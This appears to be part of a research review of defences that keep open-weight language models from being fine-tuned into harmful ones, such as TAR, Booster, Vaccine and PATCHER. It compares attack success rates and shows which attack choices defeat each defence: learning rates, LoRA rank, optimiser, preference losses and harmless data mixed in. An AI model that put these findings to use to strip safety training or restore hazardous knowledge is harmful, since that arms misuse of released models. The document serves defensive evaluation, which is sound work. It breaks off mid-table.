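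TAR failed in a similar way. The defended Llama-3-8B model started at about 25% accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, which is chance level. In the original evaluation, two of three full-parameter attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. When each attack was repeated five times, its best run exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. Average results understate the risk because an attacker can keep the best of several attempts. If each run independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%.

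The training code also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced RepNoise's original code with a widely used Hugging Face trainer, the attack became more consistent and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The trainers differed in small ways, including which tokens counted towards the loss. Attacks on TAR were also more stable and generally more successful with the Hugging Face trainer.

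The learning-rate schedule affected how reliably attacks on TAR succeeded. Two attacks both ran for 1,000 steps with AdamW, a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. One raised the rate over 30 steps and then held it constant, and its results varied widely between seeds. The other raised the rate over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, and it largely restored the model's knowledge every time. If the cosine ended at zero, the learning rates in this second attack added up to only about half the total in the first.

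Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps. TAR left the model with extremely large gradients at its released weights, so early updates made the loss jump and probably damaged the model. A slower start avoided the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly. They suspect that TAR's protection depends on this early instability and would disappear once training is stable. Booster instead aims for small gradients at the released weights, so this explanation probably doesn't extend to it.

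Some of the apparent protection came from how the models were tested. An early TAR model scored near 25% on WMDP when evaluators compared its probabilities for the letters A to D. Its accuracy rose above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues used Llama-3's chat format and read the answers from the model's full replies. A later version of TAR fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The choice of training data also mattered, since fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour.

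These results cover two defences, neither of which relies on a single simulated weight step. Qi and colleagues tested only the hazardous-knowledge version of TAR, because the reported gains for the refusal version were marginal. Their experiments show that evaluations of any such defence can easily mislead, but they do not measure how Booster or Vaccine would respond to the same changes.

### What low-rank and full updates can reach

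A rank-r adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The change BA is a sum of at most r matrices, each the product of one column and one row. Full-parameter fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can produce a sum of up to 4,096 such matrices. If all 4,096 contribute equally to a full update, the best rank-32 approximation captures less than 1% of the update's squared length. If a few dominate, the approximation can be almost perfect.

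A low-rank adapter limits the directions in which the weights can change, but the attacker can move them as far as they like within those directions. The success of an adapter attack therefore depends on whether some low-rank change can remove the model's refusals. Low-rank attacks have succeeded on many models, which shows that one often can.

At the same learning rate, low-rank training normally starts with much smaller steps than full-parameter training. The low-rank update is the product BA, and B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual starting variance of A, which puts its typical entry at about 0.009 for a matrix of this width. After one AdamW step, a typical entry of BA at rank 32 is then about one-twentieth of the learning rate,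 unless the program rescales the product. A full-parameter step can change each entry by the whole learning rate. The gap narrows as A and B grow, but at small learning rates a low-rank attack can remain much weaker simply because its steps are smaller.

### One-step defences under both kinds of attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* includes the most direct comparison for Booster and Vaccine. The attacks trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps in batches of four, on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts:

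| Weights updated | Learning rate | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00001 | 56.0% | 57.4% | 72.6% |
| All | 0.00005 | 90.0% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00005 | 79.5% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.00001 | 7.5% | 3.7% | 51.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.00005 | 80.5% | 76.1% | 86.0% |

For the model with ordinary safety training, updating all the weights instead of a rank-32 adapter raised the rate from 0.4% to 56.0% at the lower learning rate, but only from 79.5% to 90.0% at the higher one. Much of the apparent weakness of low-rank attacks therefore came from a learning rate that was too small for them. A defence tested on this model only with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001 would have looked excellent even if it did nothing, because that attack rarely succeeded without a defence.

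Booster made no measurable difference to the full-parameter attack at a learning rate of 0.00001. Its 57.4% is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. On two other sets of harmful prompts, Booster did about five points worse than ordinary safety training. It also made little difference on larger models. AdvBench rates were 52.0% with Booster and 56.2% with ordinary training on Qwen3-4B, and 88.4% and 90.7% on Llama-3-8B.

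Booster's clearest advantage was against rank-32 adapters at the higher learning rate, where it lowered the AdvBench rate by 16 points. Averaged over all three prompt sets, the advantage was 5 points, and it disappeared at rank 128. Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in five of the six comparisons. It did better only at a learning rate of 0.00005 with all weights updated. When that learning rate doubled, Vaccine's rate rose to 87.2%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training.

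The choice of judge affects the comparison. These rates come from a single judge, the language model Qwen3-Max. For the full-parameter attack at a learning rate of 0.00001, four other judges gave Booster an average attack success rate 11 to 17 points higher than that of ordinary safety training. The researchers who ran the comparison also had a reason to find weaknesses in Booster, which competes with their own method, PATCHER, although they did search for good settings for Booster. An independent test in which Booster's developers tuned its full-parameter training would be more convincing.

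Booster may also have hindered learning in general. After the low-rank attacks, its models solved 2% to 8% of school mathematics problems, while models with ordinary safety training solved 9% to 16%, even though most of the training data consisted of such problems. If a defence resists harmful data partly by making a model hard to train on anything, it also hinders legitimate customers who want to train the model.

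### Are low-rank attacks weaker in general?

The choice between low-rank and full updates clearly mattered for TAR. TAR's original evaluation included two attacks that differed only in that one updated all the weights and the other used LoRA. The LoRA attack largely broke the defence, while the full-parameter attack only partly recovered the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues reproduced the LoRA result. This result fits their account of TAR's unstable first steps, because a LoRA adapter starts with no effect and changes the model gradually, but they did not test this explanation.

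Low-rank attacks also caused most of the damage described in the previous section, where Zloczower and colleagues used only LoRA. Updating all the weights wasn't necessary, though it might have been faster.

Liang and colleagues compared low-rank (LoRA) and full fine-tuning in a related setting, where an attacker tampers with part of the training data and an honest developer then trains on it. LoRA was more robust to backdoors, where the attacker teaches the model to respond to a hidden trigger, but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to make the model perform badly.

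Their theory attributes both results to LoRA's simpler response to training data. It compares how strongly clean and tampered examples push the model in the same direction, assuming that the network's layers are infinitely wide and that the two methods differ in only one layer. Real fine-tuning meets neither condition, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Neither the experiments nor the proof covers an attacker with open weights, who chooses all the data and the rank and can retrain with different settings if the first attempt fails.

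### When a higher learning rate fails the attacker

Raising the learning rate strengthens an attack only up to a point. In the full-parameter attacks on the undefended Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average attack success rate rose from 51% at 0.00001 to 80% at 0.00005, then fell to 70% at 0.0001. With rank-32 adapters, raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 16% to 9%, a drawback for an attacker who wants the model to be capable as well as compliant.

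This gives the attacker a range of usable learning rates. Lower rates make too little progress, and higher rates damage the model. A defence could succeed by making that range very narrow, as SpecDef attempts. The earlier defences that Rosati and colleagues tested left it wide. RepNoise, TAR and NPO with SAM all failed at every rate from 0.000005 to 0.00003, a sixfold range, and perplexity did not double in any of those attacks.

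## Does the protection hold on data that was not simulated?

Protection against simulated harmful data carries over only partly to other harmful datasets, and it weakens when an attacker mixes harmful examples with general instructions instead of school mathematics. Fine-tuning on some harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Booster's test on purely harmless data could not detect this effect because the dataset it used did almost no damage even to an undefended model.

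### What has to carry over

Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss after a step along the gradient of the defender's harmful examples. If training makes that gradient small, no small step can lower the loss on those examples by much, even if the attacker's data produces a step in a different direction from the simulated one. For the defence to work, the loss must also be flat on the attacker's harmful answers, which may differ from the defender's examples. The model must also still refuse harmful requests after the step, which Booster's objective doesn't directly require.

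How much a defence helps on another harmful dataset depends on how closely the attacker's gradient on that dataset aligns with the defender's gradient on the simulated data. Alignment is usually measured by the cosine c between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A defence that only removed the slope along the defender's gradient would leave the attacker with √(1 − c²) of the original slope, which is 80% when c is 0.6 and 44% when c is 0.9. A real defence may do better, since Booster computes its simulated step on a new batch at every update and so covers many directions.

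Booster can fail even on new examples from the same dataset. When Huang and colleagues computed its simulated step from only 20 BeaverTails examples, the attack success rate was 54.0%, compared with 33.7% for the undefended model. Their attacks also used BeaverTails, so they tested Booster on new examples but not on a new kind of harmful data.

### Other harmful datasets

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* includes a test with new kinds of harmful data. Booster and PATCHER both trained with harmful examples from BeaverTails. The attacks then used harmful examples from BeaverTails, from PKU-SafeRLHF (a later collection with the same lead author) or from Toxic-DPO. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B after full-parameter fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of test prompts:

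| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6% | 57.5% | 34.6% |
| Toxic-DPO | 57.5% | 58.5% | 48.1% |

PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 30 percentage points to 21 and then to 9. Booster had no advantage on any of the three datasets, so these results are weak evidence about whether its protection transfers.

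PATCHER's results differed greatly between the two sets of test prompts, which the averages don't show. On prompts from BeaverTails, its rate hardly depended on the attacker's data, at 18.1%, 18.8% and 15.7% in the order of the table. On AdvBench, it rose from 18.2% to 37.1% and then to 71.4%. The model with ordinary safety training scored 76.1% on AdvBench after the Toxic-DPO attack. That is less than five points above PATCHER, and the difference could be noise, given standard deviations of 2.4 and 6.2. PATCHER seems to have protected best against the kind of request it had trained on. It protects much less against an attacker who uses different data and also wants answers to different requests.

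Overlapping gradients could explain why PKU-SafeRLHF was easier for PATCHER to resist than Toxic-DPO, but the experiments did not measure the cosines between the datasets' gradients. Toxic-DPO may also be more effective training data for some requests. Compared with training on BeaverTails, training on Toxic-DPO raised the ordinary model's AdvBench rate by 20 points but lowered its rate on BeaverTails prompts by 14.

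### Harmful examples in an ordinary task

When an upload mixes harmful and harmless examples, its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the two parts. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of a customer's data and the gradient of safety training. A negative value means a small training step on the customer's data makes safe answers less likely. The cosine was 0.02 for purely harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

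So even with purely harmful data, the cosine was far from −1, the value at which the attacker's step would be the exact opposite of the defender's. SAM-based defences assume the two steps are approximately opposite, and for refusals that approximation looks poor. Noise from small batches pulls measured cosines towards zero, so the true cosine may be further from zero. The overlap is certainly not due to chance, since two unrelated directions in ten million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 in magnitude.

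In the original Booster experiments, the defence reduced the attack success rate at every share of harmful data, but by a smaller proportion as the share grew. When 5% of the 1,000 examples were harmful, it cut the rate from 21.9% to 4.8%, a reduction of 78%. The reduction was 71% at a share of 15% and 59% at 20%. All these attacks lasted 2,000 steps, so longer attacks cannot explain the decline, although a larger share also meant more distinct harmful examples.

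The share alone is a poor measure of how severe an attack is. Some of Huang and colleagues' runs used the same number of harmful examples, each repeated 20 times, but different amounts of harmless SST2 data:

| Harmful examples | Total examples | Harmful share | Steps | Undefended | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 21.9% | 4.8% |
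| 150 | 1,000 | 15% | 2,000 | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 61.7% | 25.5% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |

In each pair, the run with the lower harmful share did more damage. A likely reason is that it also ran for more steps, and AdamW's rescaling keeps the steps from shrinking in proportion to the harmful part of a batch. An evaluation that reports only the percentage of harmful data therefore omits much of what determines the result.

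Raising the harmful share of the data may also have little further effect beyond about 10%. In Yi and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning without a defence produced harmful answers to 34.9% of prompts at a 5% share, 51.0% at 10% and 53.8% at 25%. With their own method, SafeGrad, the rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% throughout. During fine-tuning, SafeGrad removes the part of each update that opposes the safety gradient. It therefore doesn't depend on predicting what the customer will upload, but the provider must control the training.

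Averaged over the proportions of harmful fine-tuning data tested, PATCHER also lowered attack success rates by 59% on AdvBench, 44% on BeaverTails and 48% on HEx-PHI, relative to ordinary safety training. The benefit was clearest when 5% to 50% of the data was harmful. The harmless data in these tests was GSM8K, and this choice affected the results.

With the number of harmful examples unchanged, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports these average attack success rates for three harmless datasets. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions, and Code-Alpaca is its counterpart for programming:

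| Harmless part of the data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | 48.7% | 63.6% | 36.2% |
| Alpaca | 48.8% | 70.7% | 42.8% |

With Alpaca, PATCHER's advantage fell from 30 points to 6, and Booster did 22 points worse than ordinary safety training. Booster's weak result on AlpacaEval in its original tests could have come from that attack's 7,000 steps, but here changing the harmless data was enough to make both defences look worse.

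The paper suggests that general instructions interfere more with safety than mathematics does because they are more like harmful training data. If so, the model with ordinary safety training should also have got worse, but its rate fell slightly. PATCHER simulates attacks with harmful data only, so training on general instructions may move the weights in directions the simulation never covered. The researchers had also used Alpaca to teach the base models to follow instructions before any safety training, so training on Alpaca again may partly undo the safety training. The paper gives no standard deviations for the Alpaca and Code-Alpaca runs, so small differences in these rows mean little.

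The harmless part of an upload can make a model more likely to refuse as well as less likely, and training on mathematics problems can undo some of the damage from harmful data. When 400 harmful steps came before 1,600 steps on GSM8K, the average rate was 30.2% with ordinary safety training, 40.9% with Booster and 21.9% with PATCHER. In the reverse order, the rates were 44.5%, 63.5% and 30.8%.

### Training on harmless data alone

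Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST2 with no harmful examples and measured a harmful-answer rate of 1.3% for the undefended model and 1.9% for Booster. Booster did not make this innocuous task dangerous, but there was almost no damage for it to prevent. The clearer difference was in accuracy on the sentiment task, which was 92.9% with Booster and 81.5% after ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training had made the model refuse some harmless prompts as well.

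Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals. This is consistent with the SST2 result because the two datasets train the model to give very different answers. SST2 prompts ask for a single word, "positive" or "negative", and if that habit spreads to harmful prompts, the model gives a useless one-word reply. Alpaca trains the model to answer a wide range of requests directly, which leads it to comply with harmful requests if the habit carries over.

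A small shift at the start of an answer can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal 99% of the time and with a compliant phrase 1% of the time. If training on only harmless instructions raises the score of the compliant phrase by 4 relative to the refusal, the phrase's probability under the softmax formula rises from 1% to 36%.

The experiments also differed in other ways. Qi and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Huang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters at a small learning rate on a model they had aligned themselves. The data may not be the whole explanation, but later work supports the view that it matters a great deal:

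- *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work from 2024 by He and colleagues, who found that harmless examples degrade safety if they resemble harmful data in the model's representations or gradients.
- *GradShield* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which as few as 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets moved a model towards harmful behaviour.
- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage.

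The result for mathematical formats fits poorly with the mixed-data experiments, where GSM8K had the mildest effect of the three harmless datasets on both defences. A dataset may have a different effect on its own than when mixed with harmful examples, and averaging over a large dataset may hide a few damaging examples. Labels such as "mathematics" or "instructions" are also only a rough guide to the effect of a dataset's gradient.

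*Safety Offset Learning* notes that researchers have also disguised harmful training data so that each example looks harmless. Tests with openly harmful data are no evidence of protection against disguised data.

The Booster and PATCHER experiments with general instructions all included harmful examples, so it is unclear how well Booster would work with harmless instructions alone. Booster's poor result with Alpaca is a reason to test this before relying on the defence in a fine-tuning service, where most customers upload no harmful data.

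Fine-tuning on SST2, a harmless dataset, slightly raised the harmful loss in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They suggest training a model so that harmless fine-tuning raises this loss much more and offsets the harmful steps, but they left the idea for future work. It would presumably depend on the customer's task resembling the developer's harmless data.

### Relearning from unrelated data

In theory, SAM-based unlearning is more likely to protect against data that was not simulated, because its simulated step approximates the small weight change that restores the most removed knowledge. An attacker who trains on unrelated text should therefore recover less of that knowledge, for a weight change of the same size, than one who trains on the removed text.

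Fan and colleagues took the model from which they had removed hazardous biology knowledge and fine-tuned it for one epoch on 60 examples from AGNews (a news-classification dataset), GSM8K or SST2. In all three cases, NPO with SAM kept the knowledge suppressed better than NPO alone. The protection therefore extended to fine-tuning on data other than the forgotten data, at least for runs of no more than 60 updates.

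*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) is more sceptical of SAM. Its own method, ILU, trains the unlearned model to be insensitive to fine-tuning on an ordinary task such as GSM8K. SAM resisted relearning from 60 forgotten examples better than ILU did, but the paper attributes this to SAM's "prior knowledge of the attack space". The criticism is fair for that test, because the attacker's examples came from the same forget set used in SAM training. It doesn't explain why SAM also helped in Fan and colleagues' runs on unrelated data.

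The ILU experiments also covered fine-tuning on six downstream tasks. When the penalty for sensitivity to fine-tuning was too weak, the model still appeared to have forgotten the hazardous knowledge but had little resistance once fine-tuning began, so a check before release would miss the weakness.

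## Does simulating more steps solve the problem?

Simulating more steps helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 greatly improved one defence, PATCHER, and lengthening it further added little. PATCHER still lost much of its advantage when the attacker changed the learning rate, the optimiser or the loss.

### One-step training against altered images

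Researchers faced a similar problem earlier when training image classifiers to withstand small changes to the pixels. Durgule (2026) describes the two standard attacks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Classifiers turned out to be more vulnerable than the one-step attack had indicated.

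Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label such altered images correctly, and it takes much less computation with the one-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast Is Better than Free* that one-step training could work about as well as multi-step training if each attack began from a random point. They also described a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a classifier could lose nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks within a single epoch while still resisting the one-step attack it was training on.

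In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) traced the collapse to strong local curvature. Suppose an attacker may raise one pixel by anything from 0 to 1, and the one-step attack always raises it by 1. The network can learn to resist this attack by having a low loss at 1 while the loss at 0.5 stays high, but a multi-step attack will find the point at 0.5. They prevented the collapse by training the network to have similar gradients throughout the permitted region.

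This history shows that a model can learn to resist one-step attacks without becoming robust to other nearby perturbations. Wong and colleagues often made one-step training work, however, so it doesn't have to fail. The comparison with fine-tuning is also limited. An image attack stays within distance ε however many steps it takes, so extra steps search the same small region more thoroughly. In a fine-tuning attack, extra steps can move the weights outside any region the defender considered.

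Durgule's experiments suggest that the shape of the loss does not reliably indicate robustness. He used 20 steps of projected gradient descent to attack small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similarly aligned gradients, but their accuracy under attack differed substantially.

### Longer simulations without an attacker

Taking more steps has had mixed results in SAM, which aims to improve performance on new data. *1st-Order Magic* (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using one, two, three or five steps to search for the nearby weights with the highest loss. Extra steps did not improve performance on new images and led to sharper solutions. However, the paper measured sharpness with a one-step perturbation, the same kind used to train the one-step version.

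*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) split a single step into several shorter ones with the same total length. The more steps it used, the further the gradient at the final point drifted from the initial uphill direction. The paper attributes ordinary multi-step SAM's difficulties to this drift. Variants that also used the gradients from intermediate points generally did better than one-step SAM, and the paper's own method usually improved with more steps. So the value of simulating more steps depends on how the training update uses them. Both papers used small perturbations and no attacker, so their results don't show how well a longer simulation would protect refusals.

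Meta-learning research gives more direct evidence that short horizons can mislead. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) automatically chose learning rates that gave the lowest loss after a short training run. Even when the short run lasted 100 steps, the chosen rates were several orders of magnitude too low for full-length training. A low rate quickly reduces the loss by reducing noise in steep directions, but it makes slow progress in shallow directions that matter later.

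Similarly, a defence that trains against a short attack may favour weights that resist the first few steps but few of the later ones. But Wu and colleagues were tuning ordinary training, so their experiments don't show how large this effect would be in a defence.

### MLAC and TAR

The idea of training a language model against a multi-step attacker is older than the one-step defences. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed "task blocking", which means making a model need so much extra data or computation to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather train a model from scratch. The paper allowed for an attacker who tries many fine-tuning settings and keeps the best result.

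Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates several steps of fine-tuning on the blocked task and trains the original weights to keep the attacker's loss high throughout those steps. In a small experiment on a BERT-style model, which analyses text instead of generating answers, MLAC largely prevented fine-tuning the model to identify a person's gender, but the model could still learn to classify professions. Simpler adversarial training that did not simulate fine-tuning did little to hinder the attacker.

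TAR applies the same approach to much larger, text-generating models. It begins with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats the following update:

1. Choose a simulated attacker from a set with different data, and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along this path, compute the gradient of a "tamper-resistance" loss, which is low if the safeguard still works.
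3. Apply the average of these gradients to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves the model's general ability.

TAR samples points along the path of each simulated 64-step attack, so one run also serves as several shorter attacks. Like Booster, TAR ignores how the simulated weight change depends on the original weights. The version that restricts hazardous knowledge trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 updates.

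The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal, even when the simulated attacks were the same length. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* first tried a loss like MLAC's, which rewards a high prediction error for the attacker. The model learned to make that error rise sharply at the start of the attack, but the error soon fell again. The paper's final method, TAR, therefore rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability widely over possible next tokens. With this loss, the attacker made almost no progress at any of the 64 simulated steps.

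Longer simulations helped too. The paper trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps on new biology data. As the number of simulated steps increased, the attacker's loss plateaued at a higher level and stayed there longer. With 64 simulated steps, the plateau lasted about 500 real steps in repeated runs, nearly eight times as long as the simulation.

When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks, they found that the outcome beyond 500 steps varied with the order of the training data. The original evaluation had missed this because a software fault limited its test attacks to data orders that had already occurred during TAR's training.

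After the fault was fixed, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after the attacks averaged 35.2% with TAR, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR's initial safeguard without the simulated attacks left accuracy at 61.6%. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. Its refusal version was much less effective, lowering the attack success rate from 72.5% to 63.9%.

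### AntiDote's generated patches

AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a second network that generates a harmful low-rank adapter from the model's internal activations. This avoids running a full attack for each defence update. AntiDote alternates between improving the hypernetwork and training the model to stay safe with the generated adapter attached.

One generated adapter could in principle have as large an effect as many fine-tuning steps, so the number of simulated steps does not meaningfully measure AntiDote's strength. Its protection depends instead on whether the generator produces changes like those real attackers make. The generator produces only low-rank adapters, so full-parameter attacks are an obvious possible weakness to test. Neither Zloczower and colleagues' experiments nor PATCHER's comparison included AntiDote.

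### PATCHER's reusable attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* designed PATCHER for full-parameter attacks. Each round has two stages:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune all the copy's weights on harmful data for 300 steps, using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001. Subtract the original weights from the result to get the displacement δ.
2. Return to the original model and train it for 1,000 updates, keeping δ fixed.

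The second stage minimises

0.5 L₊(w + δ) + 0.5 L₊(w)

where L₊ is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore learns to refuse both at its current weights and after the simulated attack. PATCHER repeats this for 15 rounds, which makes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence updates.

Reusing δ makes the long simulation practical, because running a new 300-step attack for each defence update would require 4.5 million attack steps. But δ becomes outdated as w changes, since an attack on the updated model would follow a different path.

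PATCHER's second proposition bounds the error from this reuse. If the simulated and real attacks both take T steps, reusing δ for k updates adds about

η² M₋ M₊ T k

to the bound on the relative gradient error, with M₋ and M₊ as in Proposition 1. The factor η² makes this term small when the learning rate is tiny, but T and k are large here. If ηM₋ and ηM₊ were both 0.001, it would be 0.3 for 300 attack steps and 1,000 updates. The rest of the bound would be about 0.35, so the reuse error would not be negligible.

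The experimental results support this. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 8.8% when PATCHER reused each displacement for 200 updates, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. The paper's conclusion that reuse has a limited effect within a certain window fits the first two figures. The main results use 1,000 updates, so they understate how well PATCHER can do when it recomputes displacements more often.

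Protection against one displacement also carried over to the next. Each round used new random samples of harmful data, yet the loss on safe answers rose more slowly during later simulated attacks than during earlier ones. The loss on harmful answers stayed higher than after ordinary safety training, even though PATCHER's defence objective contains no harmful answers. Booster left this loss lower than ordinary training did.

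### Results after 2,000 real steps

PATCHER's standard test is the 2,000-step full-parameter attack described earlier. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts:

| Model | Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
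| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary safety training | 56.2% | 39.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAR | 92.4% | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PATCHER | 33.1% | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 90.7% | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | TAR | 80.8% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | PATCHER | 56.4% | 26.0% | 55.5% |

For the smallest model, the paper highlights reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to ordinary safety training, which are differences of 38, 21 and 32 percentage points. PATCHER also had the lowest rate on both larger models, but the attacked Llama model still complied with more than half the prompts in two of the three sets.

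TAR's results on the two Qwen models are hard to interpret. The reproduction used 250 updates, more than the 100 in TAR's own refusal recipe but fewer than the 750 in its knowledge recipe. The bigger difference may be that TAR normally starts from a model that already refuses, whereas these experiments started from instruction-following models with no safety training. With batches of four, 250 updates cover only about 1,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers, while the other defences trained for 15,000 updates.

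For Llama-3-8B, the comparison used TAR's officially released model because the reproduction ran out of memory. That model did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three prompt sets. The 91.2% on Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore weak evidence against simulating 64 steps, and is probably due more to how that copy of TAR was trained.

### How many simulated steps were enough?

The clearest evidence on whether more steps help comes from varying the length of PATCHER's simulated attack. With 50 steps or fewer, PATCHER did not give robust protection. Protection improved quickly as the number of steps rose from 50 to 300, and more slowly after that. Comparing PATCHER with Booster is less informative, because they also differ in the loss they apply after the attack and in the size of the simulated weight change.

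Even this experiment can't separate the effect of taking more steps from the effect of moving further. By the earlier estimate for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one full AdamW step is at most about 0.39 long. Fifty such steps would produce a displacement of 2.7 if their directions were unrelated and 19 if they all pointed the same way. For 300 steps, the figures are 6.7 and 116. A longer simulation may have helped because it followed the bends in the attacker's path, or because it ended further from the starting weights. Scaling the 50-step displacement to the length of the 300-step one would help distinguish these explanations.

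PATCHER still helped when the real attack took more steps. Averaged over attacks of different lengths, it lowered the attack success rate by 51.4% on AdvBench, 40.5% on BeaverTails and 44.1% on HEx-PHI compared with ordinary safety training. The paper reports that this gap stayed consistent as the attacks grew longer. But all three average reductions are smaller than those in the main test, so the protection must have been weaker at some lengths.

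These attacks trained repeatedly on a dataset of fixed size. PATCHER's protection gradually weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, although it still reduced the AdvBench rate by 42.9% on average across dataset sizes. The paper suggests that larger datasets produce noisier and more varied paths, some of which the simulation did not cover. SAM-based unlearning showed a similar pattern in much shorter attacks, where new examples did more damage than repeated ones.

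### Changing the attack

PATCHER simulates attacks with one optimiser, one learning rate and one loss. Changing any of these in the real attack could remove much of its advantage. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over the three prompt sets:

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW, learning rate 0.00001) | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 57.3% | 44.7% |
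| Learning rate 0.00005 | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Muon | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Preference loss (β = 0.1), then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Preference loss (β = 0.5), then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubled PATCHER's rate, while the rate after ordinary training rose by only 6 points. A higher learning rate moves the weights further, so this is partly another test of distance. The RMSProp result is harder to explain by distance, because RMSProp scales its steps much as AdamW does. RMSProp may take the weights along a path the AdamW simulations didn't cover.

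A preference loss trains the model to favour one answer over another, here a harmful answer over a refusal. This attack directly lowers the probability of refusals, whereas PATCHER's simulated attacker only raises the probability of harmful answers. The probability that the PATCHER model gave to safe answers dropped sharply after about 500 steps of preference training, but stayed high during attacks that used the simulated attacker's loss.

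The paper acknowledges these weaknesses and suggests simulating several kinds of attacker. Low-rank attacks at a learning rate of 0.00005 also succeeded against PATCHER more than 60% of the time on average, compared with 67.5% at rank 32 and 73.9% at rank 128 after ordinary training. The figures for altered attacks don't include variation between seeds, so differences of a few points, such as those under the preference losses, may be noise.

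### How much depends on the judge?

PATCHER's advantage also shrinks under other judges. The main results count an answer as harmful if Qwen3-Max gives it the highest of five scores. Four other language models judged the standard attack as well:

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
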